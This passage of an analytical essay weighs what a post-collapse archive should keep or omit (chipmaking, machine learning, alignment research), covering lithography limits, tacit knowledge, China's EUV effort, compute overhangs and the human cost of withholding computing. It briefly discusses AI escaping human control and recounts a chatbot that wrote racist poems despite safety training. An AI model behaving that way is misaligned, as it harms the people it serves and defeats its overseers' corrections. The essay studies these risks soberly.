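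A chip plant then builds circuits on the wafer in layers. In lithography, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Etching machines use reactive gases or acids to remove the areas that the pattern leaves exposed, and other machines add metals, insulators and traces of elements that change how the silicon conducts. The plant repeats this cycle dozens of times, so an advanced chip takes around a thousand steps over two or three months. All of this happens in clean rooms with constantly filtered air, because a speck of dust too small to see can ruin a circuit.

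With so many steps, a small failure rate at each one can ruin nearly every chip. If each of 1,000 steps leaves 99.9% of the chips unharmed, about 37% work at the end. If each step leaves 99% unharmed, about one chip in 23,000 works. A textbook can explain what each step is for, but a plant gets from 99% to 99.9% by repeatedly adjusting its own machines.

Lithography sets the limit on how small the circuits can be. The smallest detail that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

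k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which they reach by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. With k at 0.3, they print details of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an NA of only 0.33 the details shrink to about 12.

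The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), each costs around $250 million, and the most advanced are about as large as a school bus and weigh 180 tons. Each machine fires lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which produces a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius, and directs the resulting light with mirrors that take months to make. It has about 100,000 components from 5,000 suppliers.

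No archivist could store full instructions for building an EUV machine, because the suppliers keep their parts of the knowledge as trade secrets. ASML told Reuters that even inside the company, only select employees can see the EUV information. Archivists can choose whether to include the principles of chipmaking, which are in textbooks and patents, but they have no such choice about the rest because they don't have it.

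The textbooks may matter more for simple chips. Sam Zeloof, a hobbyist, began making chips in his parents' garage as a high-school student, learning largely from publications of the 1960s and 1970s. His first chip, in 2018, had six transistors, the tiny switches that make up a circuit. By 2021 he had made one with 1,200, about half as many as Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971. He used second-hand laboratory equipment and a modified video projector for the lithography, and he bought his wafers ready-made. A survivor could not buy wafers or a projector, so even simple chips depend on other industries. A current AI chip has some 200 billion transistors, more than 100 million times as many as Zeloof's.

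Survivors may not need the most advanced lithography machines. In the early 2020s, companies trained large language models on Nvidia's A100, a chip made by printing the finest patterns with several DUV exposures instead of EUV. DUV machines are one generation older, but they still require lenses, light sources and materials that only a handful of firms can make today.

An archive can explain generators and electrical transformers in a few chapters, and any sensible archivist would include them because hospitals and water pumps need power too. Electricity has to come before chipmaking, since silicon furnaces and clean rooms cannot run without a reliable supply. The first public power stations opened in the 1880s, more than sixty years before the first transistor. Large AI systems need a great deal of power, especially if their chips are old and inefficient, but a country able to make the chips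 in quantity should be able to build the power stations.

### What skilled people know

Some of what chipmakers and engineers know is not in any document. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reproduces definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge by the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so copy and pass on in documents. Tacit knowledge has not been formulated, and perhaps cannot be, so documents alone are not an effective way to pass it on.

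In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers, and concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing a bomb. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

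In a summary for The Independent, the two sociologists write that physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, badly misjudged how hard it would be to design a bomb. The physicists thought the hard part was obtaining enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

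The United States later had to relearn part of this work. Its W76 submarine warhead contains a secret material codenamed Fogbank, which a government plant made in the 1980s. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts that in 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, decided to make it again. By then the agency had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, according to government auditors quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*.

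GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the agency knew it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities, and planned to build a new plant early, practise in an old pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned. The production problems cost $69 million, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008.

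Better records apparently could not have solved the whole problem. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, the new Fogbank lacked an impurity that the original material had needed, because modern cleaning methods had removed the impurity's source. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded that it did. Once the new team found it, they could control the quality better than their predecessors had. In its own account, on the website of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency judged the new material at least as good as the old.

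Fogbank is a weaker example of lost knowledge than people sometimes claim. A writer for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues from the auditors' report that poor planning and management contributed at least as much to the delay as the shortage of trained staff. The agency recovered the process in about eight years, but it had some records, an old pilot plant, existing warheads to examine and the backing of a rich government, and it was trying to remake only one material. Survivors who wanted modern chips would have to recover hundreds of materials and processes, usually with fewer clues.

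Machine learning involves tacit knowledge too. Researchers learn which training settings tend to work and how to recognise a run that is going wrong, and much of this never reaches their papers. But a computer can carry out a program exactly as written, so a newcomer can run Karpathy's 200 lines, change one and see the effect within a minute or so. Somebody who changes one step in a chip plant may wait weeks for the result and then struggle to tell which of a thousand steps caused it. Given enough computing power, survivors would probably rebuild the tacit skills of machine learning much faster than those of chipmaking.

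A collapse would destroy a great deal of tacit knowledge even if archivists withheld nothing. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a nuclear weapons complex as a large network of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings. In his account, a state has to unravel this network to make disarmament hard to reverse, and letting tacit knowledge erode is only one part of that process. A catastrophe that scattered chip engineers and closed their suppliers would unravel the chip industry in much the same way. Removing the textbooks as well would add to the loss, but by less than the catastrophe itself.

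### China's attempt to rebuild what others withhold

China is now trying to reproduce EUV machines, which other countries have deliberately kept from it. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to stop ASML from selling the machines to customers in China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. Reuters found that Chinese scientists completed a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

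The project's spending suggests what was scarce. China could already read the published research and patents on EUV. It offered chip specialists working abroad signing bonuses of three to five million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000), and recruited former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. The project also salvaged parts from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while a camera over each desk recorded their work. The biggest obstacle was the optics, because researchers could not obtain mirrors like those the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML.

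The prototype had not exposed a wafer by the summer of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. One Chinese team's light source converted 3.42% of its laser energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. Another source produced around 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reported that in October the startup Langdao Silex showed a source of just over 15 watts and expected to need another three to five years to commercialise it. Experts cited by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, the materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho, suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

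Progress on the older DUV machines has been faster. Tom's Hardware reports that a state-owned company has begun building immersion machines, which put a liquid film over the wafer, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML installs roughly 130 a year. An earlier Chinese immersion machine, in testing since 2025, resembles ASML's 2008 model. Many of the critical parts for the new machines still come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production. In November 2026, the toolmaker SMEE said that more than 90% of the key components in its own chipmaking lithography systems were Chinese (DIGITIMES, 2026, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*).

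Outsiders have sometimes been too pessimistic about this work. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) points out that in June 2026 the AI Futures Project expected China to make immersion machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s, and that a month later news came that the first five would ship that year. Five machines are not commercial scale, so the forecast may still prove right. But the news is a reason to be careful with confident claims that a determined country cannot catch up.

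Catching up has nonetheless been slow, even in very favourable conditions. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China's campaign for self-sufficiency began around 2019, so if China produces working chips in 2030, the effort will have taken about eleven years, and commercial production would come later. China had thousands of engineers, a large electronics industry, second-hand parts and the knowledge that the machine could work. Jeff Koch, an industry analyst who once worked for ASML, told Reuters that the existence of commercial EUV means China is not starting from zero. Survivors of a collapse might also know that EUV works, but they would probably have few of China's other advantages.

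### What leaving out the documents would delay

Documents would still help chipmakers. In the early 1960s, the electrical properties of the type of transistor now used in nearly every chip drifted unpredictably, and researchers took years to discover that traces of sodium were the cause. One sentence in a textbook would spare survivors that search. They could also learn from an archive to use silicon rather than germanium, which the first transistor makers preferred. Facts like these might save a decade or more on the way to the first simple chips, and part of that time saving would carry over to every later generation.

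But an archive probably saves less time on more advanced chips. Near the frontier, published principles are only a small part of what a plant needs, and survivors would spend most of their time setting up suppliers, training staff and finding faults. Removing the chipmaking books would therefore do the most harm to production of the simple chips that run radios, pumps and medical equipment. It would also delay the chips that advanced AI needs, but mainly because survivors would start later, and the delay would be small compared with the many decades they would need anyway.

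An archivist can remove nearly all of the method, but doing so may not delay advanced AI, which has to wait for whichever input arrives last. Suppose survivors have enough fast chips 150 years after the collapse. Leaving the method out of the archive would cause no delay if they rediscovered it by year 140, but a 20-year delay if they rediscovered it only in year 170. The earlier date looks plausible because researchers in the first civilization had published the chain-rule method of training networks by 1986, about a quarter of a century before they had chips that could make the most of it.

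The drawback of the 20-year delay in the second case is a compute overhang. If chips are the only other input survivors have to wait for, they will spend any delay from withholding the method with fast chips that they don't yet know how to use for AI. The longer the delay, the larger the overhang when it ends.

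## Leaving out one part and keeping the rest

An archive that left out machine learning would let survivors build up hardware before they knew how to use it for AI. If chipmaking were left out instead, they would have AI methods but not yet the hardware to run them. Survivors might also inherit AI methods without the research on making AI safe, even if no archivist chose to omit it.

### Chips without machine learning

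If the archivist removed the material on machine learning but kept chipmaking and general computing, electricity would return first, then radios, simple chips and programmable computers. People would then make faster chips for weather forecasts, aircraft design and games, as they did the first time. Advanced AI would come last, once somebody worked out how to train large neural networks, and by then fast enough chips might have existed for years.

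A compute overhang grows quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. At that rate, if the chips are good enough in year 150 after the collapse and nobody finds the method until year 170, the same money will buy about 190 times (1.3²⁰) as much computing by then. A training run that would have cost a billion dollars in year 150 would cost about five million. After a thirty-year gap, the factor would be about 2,600 and the run would cost less than $400,000.

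Only a few governments and very large companies can spend a billion dollars on one experiment, but a university department might be able to spend $400,000. An overhang could therefore lead more developers to compete as well as speed up AI progress, and it would be hard to monitor so many small developers.

Cheaper chips alone would not get survivors to advanced AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. At that pace, a 190-fold increase takes less than four years and a 2,600-fold increase less than six. Chips improve much more slowly, so most of the growth must have come from bigger budgets. Survivors could also raise their budgets once they had seen a small model work.

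Abundant chips also make a good method more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the scale of models in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 350. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest test models had fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers. If the estimate is roughly right, though, survivors who discovered the transformer late would gain much more from it at once than the first civilization did.

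They would probably refine it faster as well, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an illustrative scenario in which slower growth in computing also slows the improvement of methods, delaying one milestone from 2029 to 2033.

### Evidence from the debate over pausing AI

Most of the evidence about overhangs comes from arguments over pausing AI, since a pause would create a similar gap if chipmakers carried on regardless. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, went through several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies. The researcher wanted cases where an outside event had stopped progress and a rapid catch-up had followed, but found no good ones, according to *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*

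The land speed record was the closest case. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, although they did not quite return to the old trend.

The researcher suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled people drift away from a banned field. Makers of the main input also lose customers, so they improve it more slowly.

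The first two reasons hardly apply to a gap in an archive. No government enforces the gap, so it closes as soon as someone finds the method, and no ban has scared investors away. The argument about lost customers only partly applies. Chips improved for decades before AI was an important market for them, but AI companies now pay for much of the progress, so survivors without AI might not keep up the rate of 1.3 times a year.

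A reader of the AI Impacts blog offered another reason why AI might be an exception. Many technologies are limited by how much research has been done on them, but AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI.

The size of the jump depends on the rate of improvement. *Against argument from overhang risk* cites a recent chip shortage as evidence that a pause would not lead to a sharp jump. A commenter replied that if chipmakers released three new generations during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing afterwards. If chips improved by a factor of 1.3 a year instead, it would buy only 2.2 times as much. The outcome of a short pause therefore depends largely on which rate is assumed, but over several decades even the slower rate produces a large overhang.

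An overhang matters only if somebody can use it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that if a limit on training is stable and nobody can evade it, what laboratories would do without it makes no difference. Survivors would have no such limit unless they remembered why they needed one.

Some people, including OpenAI head Sam Altman in 2023, have used the overhang as a reason to hurry. They argue that if the best AI always takes up most of the world's chips, no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of fast copies. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They think AI may cross a threshold of intelligence and then quickly design much more efficient successors. They also point out that the chips used to train a model become free to run it once training ends.

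The second point can be put into numbers. As before, a model with a trillion adjustable numbers takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per adjustable number, or 2 × 10¹². If a group of chips trained the model in 100 days, the same chips could then run it to produce about 2.6 million words a second, roughly as many as a million people talking at once. The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at producing text than at training on it. Some overhang would exist whatever the archivist left out, but a gap in the archive would add to it.

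Governments could choose between similar policies today. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by holding back improvements in methods while computing power grows. One commenter observed that an unexpected breakthrough in methods would therefore have a much larger effect than if governments had restricted chips instead. Another preferred to restrict chips and let methods advance slowly, which they thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. An archive without machine learning resembles the published plan, except that nobody would be watching for a breakthrough in methods.

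Pausing one activity can achieve very little if the others continue. At the end of November 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his group's model slightly underestimated this effect. The company was continuing its other research, so it could presumably make up most of the lost time.

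Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* offers a more hopeful view of accumulated hardware. In its main scenario, computing power quadruples every year. A laboratory that waits a year can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. One version of this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. After a 190-fold increase in computing power, survivors could follow the old path with less than 0.3% of their computing.

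But Gan's laboratory has AI systems to study while it waits, and a regulator makes it keep to the slower path. Survivors who found the method unexpectedly would have no such systems and no regulator, and would be tempted to use all their chips at once. A jump therefore seems more likely after a gap in an archive than after a pause governments had planned, though the historical evidence for such jumps is thin.

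### Theory without chips

If the archivist instead removes chipmaking and keeps machine learning and alignment research, survivors could study the theory as soon as they had schools and mathematicians. Weak AI would return with the first programmable computers, and advanced AI would follow once chips were fast enough. Because the method would be known from the start, nobody would suddenly discover it when many fast chips were already available.

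In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill imagines a similar case, in which researchers already had human-level algorithms at the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field. He thinks this would have been good, because building up computing power is slower and easier to control than improving software.

Rough figures support his claim about speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that methods improve about threefold a year and hardware about 1.3-fold. Together they multiply what a fixed budget can achieve by 3.9 a year, so a thousandfold gain takes about five years. If the best methods are already known, only the hardware improves, and the same gain takes about 26 years. However, budgets would probably grow, because people who knew that the methods worked would have good reason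 to spend more on chips.

Another commenter thought MacAskill's alternative history would have gone badly. AI would have started slowly but then sped up technology in general, including chipmaking, before anyone had thought about alignment. After a couple of decades, people might have lost too much control to regain it. This objection is weaker for survivors who inherit alignment research, since they would know about the problem before they had a computer.

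A cautious society could also restrain AI development by controlling scarce chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that today's AI research depends on large amounts of computing from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone trying to restrain that research considerable leverage. Survivors who knew what large collections of fast chips could do might use that leverage from the start.

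The main attraction of this order is that it gives more time for theory. In an online discussion about preparing for the loss of industry, one commenter argued that losing supercomputers would hurt alignment research much less than AI development. Someone replied that a society without industry could support few researchers, who would be limited to mathematics on paper. A commenter on *AI 2040* wanted the world to have less computing power, because they thought it was basically useless to a few alignment researchers who work mainly on theory, and would remain so for decades.

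Many alignment researchers do need computing power, though. AI Futures Project says in *How to pace the US frontier* that some safety research requires a lot of it, for experiments or for monitoring AI systems as they work. Like Bostrom, the group considers extra time more valuable late in development, but survivors studying theory without computers would get that time early.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, has more faith in theory. In a podcast interview with Reed (2026), he said that AI companies have explored it far too little because experiments have worked so well for them. He expects AI to behave differently once it surpasses its human supervisors. All the evidence so far comes from weaker systems, and experiments can only test systems that fall short of superintelligence. His new organisation, Resolution, hopes to use mathematical models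 to show where a particular approach to alignment must fail, so that companies can abandon it. Survivors could use such a result even if they never completed the theory.

But Resolution plans to combine its theory with small experiments, and to have AI systems propose conjectures and check proofs. Irving also described a surprise that shows why experiments matter. His former colleagues at DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When they trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. A theorist might suspect that good behaviour won't carry over to a new task, but would struggle to predict that particular failure from theory alone.

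So survivors would probably be better prepared after generations of theory, but many of their ideas would be untested. The survivors would have to do most of the testing in the decades between the first computers and the first dangerous systems.

Removing the chipmaking books adds little to this benefit, since advanced chips would take many decades to make even with the books. An archivist who wants theory to come before powerful AI can mostly achieve that by including alignment research.

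### AI methods without alignment research

Survivors could easily inherit AI methods but lose the research on making AI safe. An encyclopaedia or computing textbooks can explain how to train a neural network. Alignment is a much smaller field, most of its work exists only as digital files, and a few researchers hold much of the practical skill. Unless somebody deliberately archives alignment research, it is likely to disappear before the knowledge of how to build AI.

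MacAskill's post on second runs describes a range of outcomes. At the optimistic end, survivors keep a fairly complete account of how to align AI, and at the pessimistic end they lose nearly all of it. A commenter suggested that he instead compare the loss of alignment knowledge with the loss of AI knowledge. MacAskill replied that the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" still seemed right, because survivors who kept the alignment knowledge could use it and would face less risk.

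The commenter then said that losing all the alignment research while keeping everything about how to build highly capable AI would be worse than MacAskill's pessimistic outcome. But they began to doubt this in the same comment, because knowledge of AI methods might make it easier to do meaningful alignment work during the second run, and that could matter more than having the old research. This reasoning assumed that computing power would be what held AI back.

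A timeline shows why the assumption matters. Suppose survivors build their first programmable computers in year 100 and have chips fast enough for advanced AI in year 150. If the archive contains the AI methods, researchers can train weak models from year 100 and have 50 years to study how they go wrong. If survivors have to rediscover the methods and manage it in year 140, they have ten years. If they manage it only in year 170, they have no time to study weak models first, because the chips are already fast enough for advanced AI.

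The commenter's second thought therefore counts against removing machine learning, at least when chips are the last thing to return. The argument fails if survivors salvage or rebuild fast chips early, because the archived methods would then lead them straight to dangerous systems. It also assumes that survivors would use the 50 years to study safety. They might instead use the time to make money from weak AI, especially if nobody had told them that stronger systems could turn against them.

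Another reader of the post thought survivors might recover much of the alignment knowledge anyway, because some current techniques for making AI safe resemble those that make it capable. For example, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, both to improve its abilities and to shape its behaviour. People who rediscovered the method for one purpose would probably discover its other use. This is a fair point about today's techniques, but Irving's doubts apply here too, since nobody has shown that these techniques will still work on AI systems more capable than people.

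The overlap also makes it hard to remove AI methods while keeping alignment research. A paper on correcting a language model's behaviour usually explains how the model works and how to train it. An archivist who left out machine learning could keep the more abstract alignment theory, but would have to cut or rewrite much of the practical work.

### Differential technological development

Each of these choices changes the order in which technologies return. Differential technological development is the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, compare it to governments promoting low-emission technologies to limit the harm from climate change. They suggest delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing those that defend against it, make the dangerous technology safer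 or replace it. This requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar case about his own industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. A company or government that follows this advice can change course after seeing the results, whereas an archivist has to choose once, for readers who may live centuries later.

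The archivist can also do more to speed up work on alignment than to slow down the rebuilding of advanced AI. A good textbook on alignment will probably help anyone who reads it, while one surviving copy of a machine-learning textbook can undo the effort of removing the rest.

Delaying AI alone would also leave people exposed to engineered pandemics for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers slowing all risky technologies together instead, but acknowledges that this may be hard to coordinate. It argues that if the other technologies kept advancing, delaying AI by one year might still reduce the total risk, but delaying it by hundreds of years probably wouldn't be wise.

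The table assumes that survivors recover their industry and find no other copy of the missing material.

| What the archive lacks | Likely order of return | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning, and with it much practical alignment research | Simple chips, fast chips, learning methods, then advanced AI almost at once | A sudden jump on cheap and plentiful chips |
| Chipmaking | Theory, small computers with weak AI, fast chips, advanced AI | Relying on alignment ideas that nobody has tested on capable systems |
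| Alignment research | Learning methods, small computers with weak AI, fast chips, advanced AI | Building powerful systems before anyone has worked out how to control them |

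## What survivors would lose

How much survivors would lose if archives withheld this knowledge depends mostly on how far they have recovered. A village digging its first latrines has no use for processors, but a country with a national power grid and large hospitals would be much worse off without them.

### The stages that came before computers

Luisa Rodriguez, who researched recovery from collapse under Dartnell's supervision, described its early stages in a rough draft from 2019 and 2020. She expects survivors to live for a while on what others left behind and to relearn farming using books, seed vaults and abandoned tools. With crop rotation, fertiliser made from ash, manure and crushed bones, and tools a blacksmith can forge, one farm worker could feed five other people, about as many as a British farm worker fed before computers existed.

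The most important health measures are just as simple. People can boil their water, dig latrines away from wells, make soap from plant oil and wood ash, and treat diarrhoea with a drink of sugar, salt and clean water. According to Our World in Data's *Child and Infant Mortality*, about half of all newborns died before the age of 15 for most of human history. *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, by the American public-health agency CDC, reports that infant deaths in the United States fell from about 100 per 1,000 births early in the twentieth century to 7.2 in 1997. The rate had already dropped below 30 by 1950, when the world had only a handful of electronic computers, so about three-quarters of the improvement came without them.

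Metalworking and early electrification did not need computers either. Rodriguez mentions a machinist who built an entire metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and civilians in the Bosnian War who made floating generators from car alternators. Researchers who fitted a traditional windmill with a generator got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, enough to keep about 95 old-fashioned 60-watt bulbs lit continuously.

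At these stages, survivors would lose almost nothing if an archive left out books on computing, and in a small archive the omission could even help them. Dartnell had 300 pages for everything, and a chapter on processors would have displaced something survivors need sooner.

### What computers added

The best figures on the later stages come from American economic history. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) estimated how much of the growth in output per hour came from information technology, counting both the equipment and software that businesses used and the growing efficiency of the industries that made them.

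| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Percentage points from information technology | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974–1995 | 1.56% | 0.77 | 49% |
| 1995–2004 | 3.06% | 1.50 | 49% |
| 2004–2012 | 1.56% | 0.64 | 41% |

Over the 38 years, these contributions compound to a gain of about 42% in output per hour, which is a lot for a society to go without. But Byrne and colleagues also give an average growth rate of about 2.25% a year since 1889, which implies roughly 2.4% a year before 1974 and 1.9% afterwards, so an economy can evidently grow fast for generations with few or no computers.

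The 42% figure is only a rough guide to what survivors would lose. It probably overstates the loss in business output, because companies without computers would have spent the money on other useful equipment. But it leaves out benefits that hardly appear in business output, such as safer surgery. *The Impact of Information Technology on Postwar US Economic Growth* (Jorgenson, 2015) found that productivity gains came disproportionately from the industries that produce information technology, but that by far the largest part of American growth came from adding workers and capital to replicate established technologies. Survivors would also be mostly replicating established technologies for a long time.

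Some tasks depend on computers far more than the economy as a whole does. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers chess, Go, weather forecasting, oil exploration and predicting protein shapes. Differences in computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the differences in performance. Ten times as much computing power made three-day temperature forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate and raised the match between predicted and real protein shapes by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale.

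In these fields, each tenfold increase adds about the same amount, so performance follows a rule of the form

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power).

Cutting a forecaster's computing power to a millionth, which is six tenfold steps, would make the forecasts about two degrees worse. If the rule holds that far down, which nobody has shown, a society with weak computers would keep many of the benefits of computing. Advanced AI, however, seems to need an enormous number of operations before it works at all. An archivist might therefore hope to let survivors have small computers but not large ones.

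Weather forecasting shows how much even the first computers can do. During the First World War, the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent weeks calculating a six-hour forecast by hand, and got it badly wrong. In 1950 a team used ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, to make 24-hour forecasts that each took about a day to compute. Within a few years, faster machines were making usable forecasts. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather prediction is worth $31.5 billion a year to the American economy. A farming society without satellites or food reserves might value storm warnings even more.

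Engineers ran regional power grids before they had digital computers, studying them with scale models that used coils and resistors to represent the power lines. Finding the voltage at every point of a large grid requires solving hundreds of simultaneous equations many times, and from the 1950s engineers increasingly used digital computers for this. Without computers, survivors could still run a grid, but they would probably need more spare capacity to protect it from failures they could not calculate in advance.

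Doctors had vaccines, antibiotics, anaesthetics and X-ray film without digital computers. The CT scanner, first used on a patient in 1971, needs a computer to turn its many X-ray measurements into a picture of a slice through the body. Magnetic resonance imaging also needs a computer to produce its pictures.

Losing computers would slow crop breeding but not stop it. Today's farmers mostly sow hybrid seed, whose offspring do not reliably inherit its high yield. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that he therefore wants granaries of older varieties for survivors to return to. Breeders would then have to raise yields again. Earlier breeders produced hybrid maize and short, high-yielding wheat mostly with field notebooks and mechanical calculators. Computers made each round of selection more effective by letting breeders combine records from thousands of plants and their relatives, and later from DNA.

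### Where an editor could cut

An editor would struggle to remove only the dangerous parts, because they are mixed with other useful knowledge. During the Second World War, prisoners built radio receivers in which a pencil point touched a rusty razor blade. The contact passed current mainly in one direction, which is enough to recover the sound from a radio signal. It was a crude semiconductor device, and the physics that explains it also explains transistors, solar cells and the detectors in modern medical scanners. An archive without semiconductor physics could still describe radios that use valves, the glass tubes that came before transistors. But valves are bulky and fragile and use a lot of power, and solar cells have no similar substitute.

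Leaving out all knowledge of semiconductors would also remove more than is needed to prevent survivors from rebuilding advanced AI. ENIAC used about 18,000 valves and could do 5,000 additions a second. At that rate, the 6 × 10²⁵ operations needed to train a trillion-parameter model would take almost 400 trillion years. The CDC 6600, a 1964 supercomputer with about 400,000 separate transistors, would still have needed more than 600 billion years. Yet machines like the CDC 6600 were fast enough for weather forecasts, power-grid studies and much scientific research.

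The best option may therefore be for archives to explain how to make single transistors but not integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon. Survivors would keep radios, solar cells and large, expensive computers. They would lose cheap electronics, including most portable medical equipment. The technical gap is small, though, because makers of good single transistors already use very pure silicon and pattern it with light. Anyone who had to wire up 400,000 separate transistors would also have a strong reason to look for a way to make them together. The first integrated circuit came only eleven years after the first transistor.

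Machine learning has no clear boundary either. Medical statisticians estimate a person's risk of heart disease from measurements such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. They multiply each measurement x by a weight w, add up the results with a constant b, and turn the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)).

Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, chooses the weights that best fit past patients by minimising the same kind of error as Karpathy's four-page program. It is also a neural network with a single unit. A larger network feeds the outputs of many such units into further units. An editor cannot remove the description of the single unit from an archive without taking a basic tool away from doctors.

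The rest of the mathematics, including the chain-rule method of training networks, also has uses outside AI. Surveyors and bridge engineers need linear algebra. Aerospace engineers used a version of the chain-rule method in the early 1960s to find efficient flight paths, and weather forecasters use it to trace forecast errors back to the starting data.

| What the editor removes | What else survivors lose | What they could still build from the archive |
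| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural networks | Software that reads scans, translates or predicts protein shapes | Every kind of computer |
| Integrated circuits | Cheap, portable and reliable electronics | Large computers with separate transistors |
| All semiconductor physics | Solar cells, transistor radios, digital medical imaging | Valve radios and valve computers |
| All digital computing | CT scans, computed forecasts, precise grid planning | Mechanical calculators and scale models |

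Leaving neural networks out of the archive would do by far the least damage to the rest of the recovery, because survivors would get little use from them before they had fast chips. However, it is also the omission that leads to a compute overhang. Keeping chips scarce would avoid the overhang but leave survivors with worse medicine, energy and communications.

### The price of a fifty-year delay

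Some of that price is in lives. Take a recovering society with four million births a year, slightly more than the United States has today, and suppose that withholding holds its medicine back for 50 years. If child mortality is one percentage point higher throughout, the number of extra deaths is

4 million × 50 × 0.01 = 2 million.

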